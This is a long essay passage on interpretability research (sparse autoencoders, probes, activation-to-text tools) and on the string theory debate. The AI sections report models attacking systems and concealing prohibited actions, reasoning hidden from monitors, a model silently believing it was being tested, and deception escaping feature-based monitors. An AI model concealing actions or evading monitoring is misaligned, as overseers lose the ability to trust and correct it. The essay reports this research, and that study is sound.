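In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind today's chatbots. They broke down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret. Within a year, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

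These features clearly pick up something real, but the loss favours a description of the activations with a low penalty, which may not be the true one. Suppose that when a model reads the word "short", its activations are the sum of two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. One means "starts with S" and the other means "the word short". An SAE that uses a separate feature for each direction has a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "starts with S" feature stays at zero for "short". Researchers call this absorption. A monitor that relied on a "deception" feature could miss some deception for the same reason.

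### What Amodei promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known public case for the agenda in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He wrote that recent results made him feel the field was on the verge of "cracking interpretability in a big way". Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within 5–10 years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems.

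Neither date has passed. The year 2027 begins in less than four weeks, and the period for the MRI runs from 2030 to 2035.

Most of the essay is plain advocacy. Amodei asked other companies to put more money into interpretability, told academics it was an ideal time to join the field, and said Anthropic's own team was hiring. He said openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. He also cautioned that researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts in a model, that a gap remained between theory and practical value, and that governments should not yet require companies to carry out interpretability scans.

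Besides asking people to pursue the agenda, he thought formal tests of this kind would probably become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models. If that happened, the public would be relying on interpretability even if it had not followed the research.

Part of Amodei's evidence was an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and he noted that some of them had used interpretability tools productively. Sam Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the experiment, had already written on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers post their work, that semantic search was a good baseline for the same task. Semantic search looks for training documents by their meaning, so it requires access to the training data but no knowledge of what happens inside the model.

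### Warnings and tests

The first warnings about SAEs concerned how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that the reconstructions were much worse than they looked. Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model worse at predicting the next word. By his estimate, it performed as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

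Readers could easily miss this because papers often reported how much of the model's performance survived, compared with deleting the layer's output altogether. If a model's prediction error is 2.0, deleting the output raises it to 12.0, and using the SAE raises it to 2.3, then the SAE has "recovered" (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 97%, of the performance. The missing 3% can still be a large loss, because when error is already this low, developers may need enormous amounts of computing to reduce it from 2.3 to 2.0.

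Leo Gao, who worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed and said the usual measure gave misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, thought the point seemed true but said nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE properly. He guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Around the same time, his team released more than 400 of them for other researchers to use.

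#### DeepMind's comparison

In March 2025 Nanda's team reported a test of that guess in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). They explained that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking its good behaviour, they should already make possible something that other methods did not. So they chose a task that matters in its own right, detecting whether a user has harmful intent.

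The baseline was a linear probe. To build one, researchers collect a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and train a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, the probe labels the request harmful. The team compared this with probes that used only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data, because a formula with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns. To test this, they held back some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests, and used them only in the final test.

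The ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE probes did well on familiar kinds of data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information.

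The SAEs did help in one way, by letting the team quickly spot accidental patterns in its data. The team cleaned these up before the comparison, which helped the linear probes too, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs. But the researchers thought that with more time, they could have found the patterns using simpler methods.

This experiment was only one of the reasons Smith and colleagues changed course. Other groups had found that SAEs performed disappointingly at steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them, and the few successes mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were really a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. They made research on improving SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field had put somewhat too much effort into them.

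#### More tests, and a dispute about what they mean

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, ran a broader comparison that year on 113 datasets. They made the task hard in ways that might favour SAEs, such as providing very little data or mislabelling some of it. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods did not consistently improve the results.

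There is no list of a real network's true concepts to check SAEs against, so in 2026 Anton Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves and trained SAEs on them. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the features that make them up. SAEs may do better on real networks, but nobody can check this directly.

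*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to judging emotions, because the standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Interpretability methods may produce plausible explanations of random networks because text has structure that even a random network preserves. A convincing label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found part of the model's own computation.

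Marks disagreed with Nanda about what the probing results meant. He thought that SAEs could decompose a model perfectly and still not give better probes, so the experiment tested a different claim from the one that mattered. He also argued that people should become less optimistic about interpretability in general when a non-interpretability method wins, and he counted linear probes used only for classification as such a method. Nanda replied that SAEs have to be useful for tasks people care about. He would have accepted a close second, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

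Both had a point, and Marks also conceded weaknesses in his own work. He had helped develop a technique that uses SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guesses people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the technique would work on harder cases, though he still thought it could help where people cannot get data that separates what a classifier should predict from what it should ignore.

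Marks also realised during the exchange that many people had hoped for much more from SAEs than he had. They wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, so they could check it for danger. He had never expected that, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful. But he agreed that people who had relied on the stronger hope probably had "a big update to make".

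### Nanda, DeepMind and Anthropic change direction

In May 2025 Nanda published a personal post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". He argued against a view he had once held, that looking inside a model is the only reliable way to catch it lying because a clever enough model can fake everything else. He now doubted that any current line of research, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable checks on systems much smarter than people, but he still thought interpretability deserved investment as one layer of defence among several.

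Nanda also corrected his reading of Amodei's essay, which he had linked with the view he was criticising. Amodei does say that a model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it is deceptive. But he also says that progress is not "all-or-nothing", and he describes using scans alongside other ways of training and aligning models. Their disagreement was over how reliable interpretability was likely to become, which is narrower than Nanda's first reading implied.

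In December 2025 DeepMind's team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. It would now try to solve problems directly on the path to making artificial general intelligence go well, choosing those where it had an advantage over other researchers, and would measure its progress by experiments.

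In March the team doubted that SAEs were the right tool, and by December it no longer treated full reverse-engineering as its main goal. It still believed that people who study the insides of models have something special to contribute to safety.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

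Lindsey's reasons were mostly about demand. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic had found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

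Lindsey also conceded that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic was using them as the basis for monitors on its live systems. But the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team would also continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

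Anthropic might still say that it has met Amodei's 2027 goal, since a tool can detect most problems without being good enough to depend on. But the update suggests the company is unlikely to meet the goal on time with the approach he described. The update is a fairly clear admission against interest, though Lindsey presents the change mainly as a response to new needs. It also appeared on a research site for specialists, whereas Amodei had addressed governments and the public. Redwood, by contrast, put its correction at the top of the blog post that had given the wrong impression.

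#### What the practical tools do

The translation tools show how the work has changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes a list of activations in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. A closer match earns a higher reward, so the pair learns to put useful information into the description.

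Anthropic used the method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. In an automated test, AI agents with the tool were better than the baselines at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without its training data, which a semantic search would need.

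Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations but doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions. SAEs have the same weakness, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their method with baselines on a practical task, which SAE researchers had been slow to do. Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers on the new method, had earlier led the large comparison of SAE probes that showed where SAEs fell short.

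### Cammarata: the field misread its evidence

While the large teams were moving away from reverse-engineering, Nick Cammarata argued that it was in much better shape than they thought. He had worked on image models with Olah at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he wrote that he and Olah had misread the example that introduced superposition.

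In 2019 the two of them had found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in an image model called InceptionV1. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of these neurons that later neurons would read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only example they published and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no one who has published another that fits the pattern.

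He also thinks the other messy neurons in InceptionV1 arose because flaws in the network's design overloaded its later layers, and that the tools of the time made these neurons look even messier. When he retrained the network with ordinary modern improvements, keeping the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer to be easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original.

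Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test because it can distinguish between the two explanations. If superposition were responsible, neurons in a smaller network should combine more unrelated concepts. He found instead that they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and that a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars.

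His figures for language models, which matter more for safety, are rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he counted each neuron's positive and negative extremes separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of these extremes had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

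Better tools and newer models may explain part of that difference, but Cammarata has also changed what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who sees only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but Cammarata can watch it develop during training and treats the later meanings as branches of the first. He says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and several, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

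#### How other researchers responded

The essay drew enormous attention. *Media Monitor* (2026), a News Room America summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University, however, said it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it misled the public about the state of the field. He estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. He also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was unclear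 how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right because they measure different things. Correct labels for 90% of a model's neurons would be a great help to researchers, but they might still be unable to explain how millions of those neurons together produce one answer.

The following month, Goodfire published its measurements of another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They took this to mean that neurons affect the model's predictions mainly when they fire strongly. They also traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

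AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

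These results are much stronger evidence than the essay. But random text is an easy comparison, and passages that almost make the neuron fire would be a harder one. Bushnaq's warning also applies, because a small rise in prediction error can correspond to a big loss in training. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but recalled that people had originally wanted interpretability to help explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may be least dependable in those situations. The writer also noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

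Cammarata's essay is partly an admission against interest, since he says that he and a close colleague were wrong about some of their best-known work and that a measurement project he started greatly underestimated how readable neurons are. But the new claim is good for his employer, which sells interpretability tools. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, published by The Information, reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. His figures may still be right, but the admission should earn him less extra trust than it would if he had nothing to gain, and outsiders should repeat the measurements. His critics also have positions to defend. Nanda's team had announced its move away from reverse-engineering ten months earlier, and Potts had helped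 create a benchmark on which SAEs did badly.

### Too late, too far or in the wrong place?

The correction on SAEs came somewhat late, although the seventeen months between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's negative results are not long for a scientific field. Linear probes were already an old method that took little compute, and researchers could have compared them with SAEs much smaller than 30 million features. Bushnaq had published his warning eight months before DeepMind's results, and other specialists largely agreed with him. If researchers had required a comparison with baselines before scaling up, they could have learned about the problem before most of the money and effort was spent.

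It is harder to say whether the large teams went too far. Potts remarks in his online notes, *Methodological disaster zone*, that researchers who work on the later stages of training also had troubles but made progress without declaring their field in crisis. Interpretability researchers may have reacted strongly because some had hoped for so much. If Cammarata is right, DeepMind and Anthropic turned away from reverse-engineering just as it was becoming practical. But neither team stopped looking inside models, and Goodfire is still pursuing reverse-engineering. In Laudan's terms, the field can pursue both approaches without relying on either, and it now seems closer to that than it was in 2024, when SAEs dominated.

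The most serious doubt is about why SAEs disappointed. The fault could have been in the SAEs themselves, in the theory of superposition that made people think they needed them, or in the hope of understanding a network completely. DeepMind first blamed the SAEs and then gave up complete understanding as its main goal. Cammarata kept that hope and blamed the theory. Marks thought that some of the bad results were weak evidence about SAEs and stronger evidence that interpretability of any kind rarely beats simpler methods. They all had largely the same evidence, and the probing experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

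A version of the experiment Amodei described could help. Researchers would plant faults in a model and give groups of investigators equal time to find them. One group would have Goodfire's neuron descriptions, another SAE features, a third Anthropic's translation tool, and a fourth only the model's outputs and a search of its training data. If neuron descriptions helped investigators find faults that the other groups missed, Cammarata's case would be much stronger. If the group without access to the model's internals did just as well as the others, that would support Marks's more general doubt.

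## String theory: a flagship without a decisive test

Interpretability researchers could settle some of their disagreements by planting faults in models and seeing which tools find them. There is no comparable test for string theory, which since 1984 has been the most popular attempt at a single theory of all matter and forces. For most of that time, physicists have argued about how much effort an untested theory deserves.

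### What string theory set out to do

Physicists have two very successful theories that do not fit together. The standard model describes the known particles and every force except gravity. General relativity describes gravity, but when physicists combine it with quantum mechanics, their calculations give infinite answers that the usual methods cannot remove.

String theorists attribute the infinities to the idea that particles are points. They suppose that each particle is a tiny string, either open or closed into a loop, and that different vibrations of the string look to us like different particles. John Schwarz explained in *Superstrings* (1987) why this helps. Two point particles merge at one exact place and time, and theorists have to choose a rule for what happens there. A loop of string traces out a tube as it moves through time, and two merging loops trace out a surface shaped like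 a pair of trousers, which is smooth everywhere, so no special point needs a rule. That leaves theorists much less to choose, and the worst of the infinities seem to disappear.

The strings would be about 10⁻³³ centimetres long. Schwarz estimated that even if accelerators became ten times more powerful every decade, physicists would have to wait almost 200 years to study anything so small directly. He hoped for indirect tests much sooner.

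Physicists came across strings while studying hadrons, the family of particles that includes the proton, as Natalie Wolchover explains in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* (2026). In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down a formula for hadrons, and others realised that it described vibrating strings. By the mid-1970s physicists had a better theory of hadrons, and the string version included an unwanted massless particle. In 1974 Schwarz and Joël Scherk proposed that this particle was the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity, and that strings could describe all the forces together.

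Hardly anyone took up the idea for ten years. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate at the California Institute of Technology, supported Schwarz and a few others in what he called "a nature reserve for an endangered species", according to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019).

### Why so many physicists joined in 1984

Any theory of the known particles has to treat left and right differently, because one of the nuclear forces acts only on left-handed particles. Such theories often have anomalies, which are terms that break the theory's own conservation laws. The standard model avoids them partly because the electric charges in each family of particles add up to zero. Schwarz counted each colour and polarisation separately, so in the lightest family six up quarks at +⅔ make +4, six down quarks at −⅓ make −2, and two electrons at −1 make another −2.

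In the summer of 1984 Schwarz and Michael Green found that the dangerous terms also cancel in string theory. The cancellation worked in ten dimensions, and only for two of the infinitely many symmetries the theory might have had. One of the two was large enough to contain the symmetries of the standard model. Within months David Gross and three colleagues built a version of the theory with that symmetry. Another team, including Edward Witten, showed how six of the nine dimensions of space might curl up out of sight and leave something like the known particles.

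Joseph Polchinski, later one of the theory's leading figures, recalls in *Memories of a Theoretical Physicist* (2017) that he had been working on unification for several years when string theory apparently achieved it. Steven Weinberg, who had shared a Nobel Prize for unifying two of the fundamental forces, told Time magazine that he "dropped everything" to learn the subject. Physicists were soon writing roughly 100 papers a month on it. Prestige probably also contributed to this interest. *David Olive* (2020), a biography of another string theorist, attributes the revival to Green and Schwarz's work and to Witten's "unique influence".

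### What the advocates promised

In 1985 Gross and his colleagues wrote that they saw "no insuperable obstacles" to deriving all of known physics from their version of the theory. Witten told Time that strings would probably lead to a new understanding of space and time, but he would not say whether the remaining problems would take five years or fifty. Schwarz told the magazine that he could not yet name a result that would show the theory was wrong.

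Two years later Schwarz was "quite confident" that physicists were closing in on a unique fundamental theory of nature, and he expected them to need a few decades to understand it properly. In the same article he warned that the theory seemed to have many solutions. Many colleagues speculated that nearly all of these would prove inconsistent. He called this "only wishful thinking", but added that optimistic guesses had often come true in this subject.

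Other string theorists were more cautious. In a 1987 lecture that he quotes in *Thirty years of Erice on the brane* (2018), Michael Duff shared the general excitement but thought his colleagues paid too little attention to the unsolved problems and expected contact with experiment too soon. Outsiders were harsher. In *Desperately Seeking Superstrings?*, Ginsparg and Glashow (1986) suggested that the study of strings might end up in schools of divinity. In *Says An Iconoclastic Nobelist*, Glashow looked back after five years on a time of "naive and infectious optimism". He was not a neutral judge, because he had proposed a rival scheme for unifying the forces.

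Nobody has yet derived known physics from string theory, so the theory has clearly fallen short of the 1985 statement. Schwarz's article has held up better because it described the main difficulties. But his confidence would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether to believe the theory, and not just whether to work on it.

### The landscape of solutions

Schwarz had hoped that theorists would find fewer versions of the theory as they understood it better, and they did. In the 1990s they discovered that the known versions were all connected. But the number of solutions grew.

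The six extra dimensions can curl up in many different ways, and each way produces a universe with its own particles and forces. To see how the number of ways gets so large, imagine 500 independent settings with ten possible values each, which gives 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. In the early 2000s theorists showed that string theory has at least that many solutions. Physicists call the set of solutions the landscape.

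Some physicists saw an advantage in having so many solutions. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which suggests that empty space contains a little energy, known as dark energy. Its density is about 10⁻¹²⁰ in the natural units of the theory, and nobody could explain why it should be so small without being zero. If the solutions' densities are spread fairly evenly, about one in 10¹²⁰ will have a value that small, which is 10³⁸⁰ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions. We could only live in a universe where dark energy is weak enough for galaxies to form, so we should not be surprised that ours has so little.

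The same calculation shows why the landscape makes string theory hard to test. Even after physicists use the cosmological constant to narrow the list, they have 10³⁸⁰ candidates left and no practical way to find the right one. Until they find it, they cannot calculate the mass of the electron or anything else that would distinguish our universe from the others.

### What the Large Hadron Collider tested

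According to supersymmetry, every known particle has an undiscovered partner. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful accelerator, has found no sign of these partners. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called this the "final nail in the coffin" in Gizmodo's *What Ever Happened to String Theory?* (2025).

String theorists had two separate reasons to expect supersymmetry, and only the second implied that its partner particles should be within reach of accelerators. The first was that supersymmetry is essential to the mathematics of string theory, but it could be hidden at energies far beyond any accelerator. The second was that some masses in the standard model seem far too small unless something keeps them small, and partners weighing roughly a hundred times as much as a proton would do that. In 1987 Schwarz wrote that if this explanation was right, physicists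 should find some of the partners soon. He also wrote that supersymmetry might turn out to be unobservable.

The LHC's results count against string theory a little, even though they did not refute a prediction of the theory. Suppose a physicist gives string theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the LHC has a 40% chance of finding superpartners if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. When the LHC finds none, her estimate should fall to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 43%. Anyone who would have treated a discovery as support for string theory has to accept some loss of confidence. Carlo Rovelli, a founder of the rival theory of loop quantum gravity, makes a similar point in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), saying that people who have devoted their lives to a theory find such losses hard to accept.

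### Smolin and Woit against Polchinski

Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* and Woit's *Not Even Wrong* brought the argument to the public in 2006. Smolin also works on loop quantum gravity. Both books made a scientific complaint and a sociological one, and the evidence for the two complaints is very different.

The scientific complaint was that after twenty years string theory had made no testable predictions, came in an apparently endless number of versions, and still had no defining equations. Smolin (2007), in *Lee Smolin's response*, added that string theorists put an optimistic slant on everything and confused hopes with results. For example, they had postponed for years the problem of what keeps the curled-up dimensions stable. He thought they should have told audiences that the theory would be an interesting candidate only if somebody solved that problem.

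The sociological complaint was that string theorists controlled the field's jobs and prestige. In *The Trouble With Physics* Smolin sympathised with colleagues who wanted to be good scientists but also wanted "the approval of the powerful people in their field". He wanted physicists to stop treating string theory as the only approach worth pursuing, though he did not want them to abandon it.

In *Strung Out*, a review of both books, David Lindley wrote that people who did not work on strings found it hard to get a job in a leading department of theoretical physics, but he gave no figures. Even a count of new professors by subject would not show why departments hired string theorists. They might have followed fashion, or the best applicants might have chosen that field. Telling these apart would require comparing the people departments hired with those they rejected. Lindley also noted that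 the first string theorists had trouble finding posts themselves. Without Gell-Mann's protection, the theory might not have lasted until 1984, and Smolin was asking for similar protection for its rivals.

In *All Strung Out?*, his review of the two books for American Scientist, Polchinski replied that physicists had few clues to test any theory against, because the standard model worked too well and the strings were too small to see. He pointed out that Weinberg had argued in the 1980s that a theory with enormously many solutions would explain why dark energy is weak, and that dark energy would probably not be zero. If string theory supplies those solutions, their number could become one of its successes instead of its worst embarrassment. Polchinski admitted that Weinberg might have got the right answer for the wrong reason.

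They also disagreed about whether dark energy had embarrassed string theorists. Smolin had written that physicists widely understood string theory to rule out a positive amount of dark energy. Polchinski answered that there had never been such a prediction, and Smolin conceded that he could not name anyone who had made one. Schwarz's article shows that in 1987 he hoped some principle would force the value to be exactly zero. His expectation turned out to be wrong, but it was not a prediction of the theory.

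Polchinski answered the sociological complaint by arguing that string theorists included many strong-willed people who would leave if they saw a better direction. He repeated in *Science or Sociology?* (2007) that the concentration on strings was overwhelmingly a scientific judgement. His argument is reasonable for people with permanent jobs, who can change subject without asking anyone, but weaker for a student choosing a thesis. Polchinski acknowledged a reasonable concern that young physicists trained only in string theory might find it harder to move.

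The exchange was sharp but fairly productive. Polchinski answered specific claims with calculations, Woit welcomed a serious response, and Smolin said that most string theorists he had dealt with since the book came out had been friendly. But nobody produced the hiring data needed to test the sociological claim.

### Can a theory earn trust before anyone tests it?

The philosopher Richard Dawid offered string theorists a defence in a 2013 book, and he restates it in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*. He says physicists trust the next prediction of general relativity because they know of no other theory that fits the same evidence and predicts something different. But they also have to assume that there aren't many such theories still undiscovered. Dawid argues that if they can have good reasons to assume this about a tested theory, they can sometimes have good reasons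 to assume it about an untested one.

He gives three kinds of reason:

1. Scientists have searched hard for alternatives and found none.
2. The theory has explained things that nobody designed it to explain.
3. Earlier theories in the same field that looked good on these grounds later passed experimental tests.

Dawid claims that all this can make a theory fairly probable, so it would be wrong to call string theory mere speculation. He does not claim that it can replace experiment.

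The argument from a lack of alternatives depends on how hard people have looked for them, so it gets weaker as a flagship approach comes to dominate its field. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think string theory is equally likely to have a good rival or none. In a field where many groups explore different ideas, researchers might have an 80% chance of finding a rival if one exists. If they find nothing, the probability that there is no rival rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. In a field that hires almost entirely from one programme, the chance of finding a rival might be only 10%, and finding nothing would raise the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 53%.

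Physicists who argue that string theory has no alternatives also have to decide what counts as an alternative. Rovelli objects that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. Loop quantum gravity, for instance, tries to explain gravity without unifying it with the other forces, so a physicist who requires a theory to do both will not count it. Daniele Oriti notes in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that careful scientists rarely claim that there is no alternative, and usually say only that their theory is the best available. Being the best available is a good reason to work on a theory, but a weaker reason to believe it.

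Hiring matters less if physicists can prove that string theory has no rivals, and some have recently tried. They start from general principles and work out which theories are possible, a method called bootstrapping. In August 2025 Clifford Cheung and three colleagues showed that strings follow if collisions at very high energies are "ultrasoft", which roughly means that they avoid concentrating energy at ever smaller points. Woit called this "sophistry", because physicists already knew that strings behave this way. In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two colleagues derived the same 1968 formula from assumptions about ordinary particles, but these included much more supersymmetry than nature shows, and the result covers only an approximation. Wolchover also quotes Astrid Eichhorn, who works on another approach to quantum gravity and doubts that it makes sense to talk about collisions at such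 high energies when space itself is fluctuating wildly. These proofs are stronger evidence than a failed search for rivals, but only for people who accept the assumptions.

Dawid's second reason depends less on who gets hired, because a calculation can be correct no matter who does it. The best example is from 1996, when Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the ways to build a certain idealised black hole from parts in string theory. Their answer matched a formula for a black hole's entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by other means in the 1970s, and they had no obvious way to force that agreement. However, nobody has measured the entropy of a real black hole, so the match shows only that two pieces of theory agree.

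The third reason is the weakest for string theory. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein checked general relativity against Mercury's orbit while still developing it, and that other theories were in circulation at the time. General relativity's success is therefore little evidence about theories that go untested for forty years.

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected to the whole approach in a 2014 article in Nature, *Defend the Integrity of Physics*. They argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and that scientists who excuse an elegant theory from testing damage public trust in science when it is already under attack. They wanted theorists to say what evidence would persuade them to abandon the theory. Lakatos would have found this too strict for a young programme, but string theory is no longer young. Dawid can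 fairly reply that he never proposed to excuse theories from testing. But the public could easily miss the difference between a theory that is probable by his criteria and one that experiments have confirmed.

### From a theory of everything to a set of tools

Many string theorists now work on other problems. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that certain string theories are exactly equivalent to ordinary quantum theories without gravity. Physicists can use this equivalence to turn a hard problem in one theory into an easier one in the other. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, smashed nuclei together and made a very hot liquid that flowed with little resistance. Polchinski reported that some of its properties were easier to model as a tiny black hole in extra dimensions than as a collection of ordinary particles. Smolin replied that these calculations use a supersymmetric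 theory, which real nuclei do not obey, and may work for reasons that have nothing to do with strings.

Duff argues in *String and M-theory* (2011) that discoveries like these are progress whether or not strings turn out to be a theory of everything, and that they would never have happened if the critics had stopped the research. Mathematicians have benefited too, as even Woit agrees. He says most "string theorists" have stopped working on the unified theory, which he considers a failure.

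Lakatos judged a theory by whether it leads scientists to facts nobody expected. By that test, the tools are progressive but the theory of everything is not. The liquid at Brookhaven is the nearest thing to a new fact, but the method could work there even if electrons are not strings. Weinberg predicted something surprising about dark energy, but he did not derive it from string theory, and theorists worked out the landscape in detail only after astronomers had discovered dark energy. The change of direction is a sensible use of what the researchers had learned, but it becomes a retreat when advocates use the tools' success as evidence for the original claim.

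### Where opinion stands

Two recent surveys asked physicists to choose the best candidate for a quantum theory of gravity. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports 78 usable answers from people at a 2024 conference. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 responses to an online questionnaire that the American Physical Society's magazine ran in 2025.

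| Best candidate | Conference, 2024 | Online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| String theory | 21% | 18.9% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 6% | 12.7% |
| Asymptotic safety | 8% | 5.3% |
| Other listed theories | 5% | 5.1% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 9% | 17.7% |
| Something else | 27% | 11.5% |
| No opinion | 24% | 28.7% |

String theory leads the named candidates in both surveys but is far from a consensus. Its share rises to 45% among online respondents who picked one of the listed quantum theories. Neither survey took a random sample, and respondents could choose a theory as the best candidate without believing it is true. We also cannot tell from the surveys whether support is falling, because they reached different groups only a year apart. Specialists may be more favourable. Wolchover's impression as a reporter is that the typical high-energy theorist at a prestigious university still gives the theory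 a good chance of being at least partly right.

String theorists describe the record in different ways. Schwarz told Gizmodo that a large part of his field was convinced it was on the right track and that "many naysayers have repented", though experimental evidence might take a long time. Thomas Van Riet, a string theorist at Leuven University in Belgium, said that twenty years ago people "promised the heavens", and that this never made sense because physicists already knew about the landscape. This admission goes against his interest as a string theorist. He blames people who popularised science and wrote grant applications, but some of the boldest promises came from leading physicists in their own journals.

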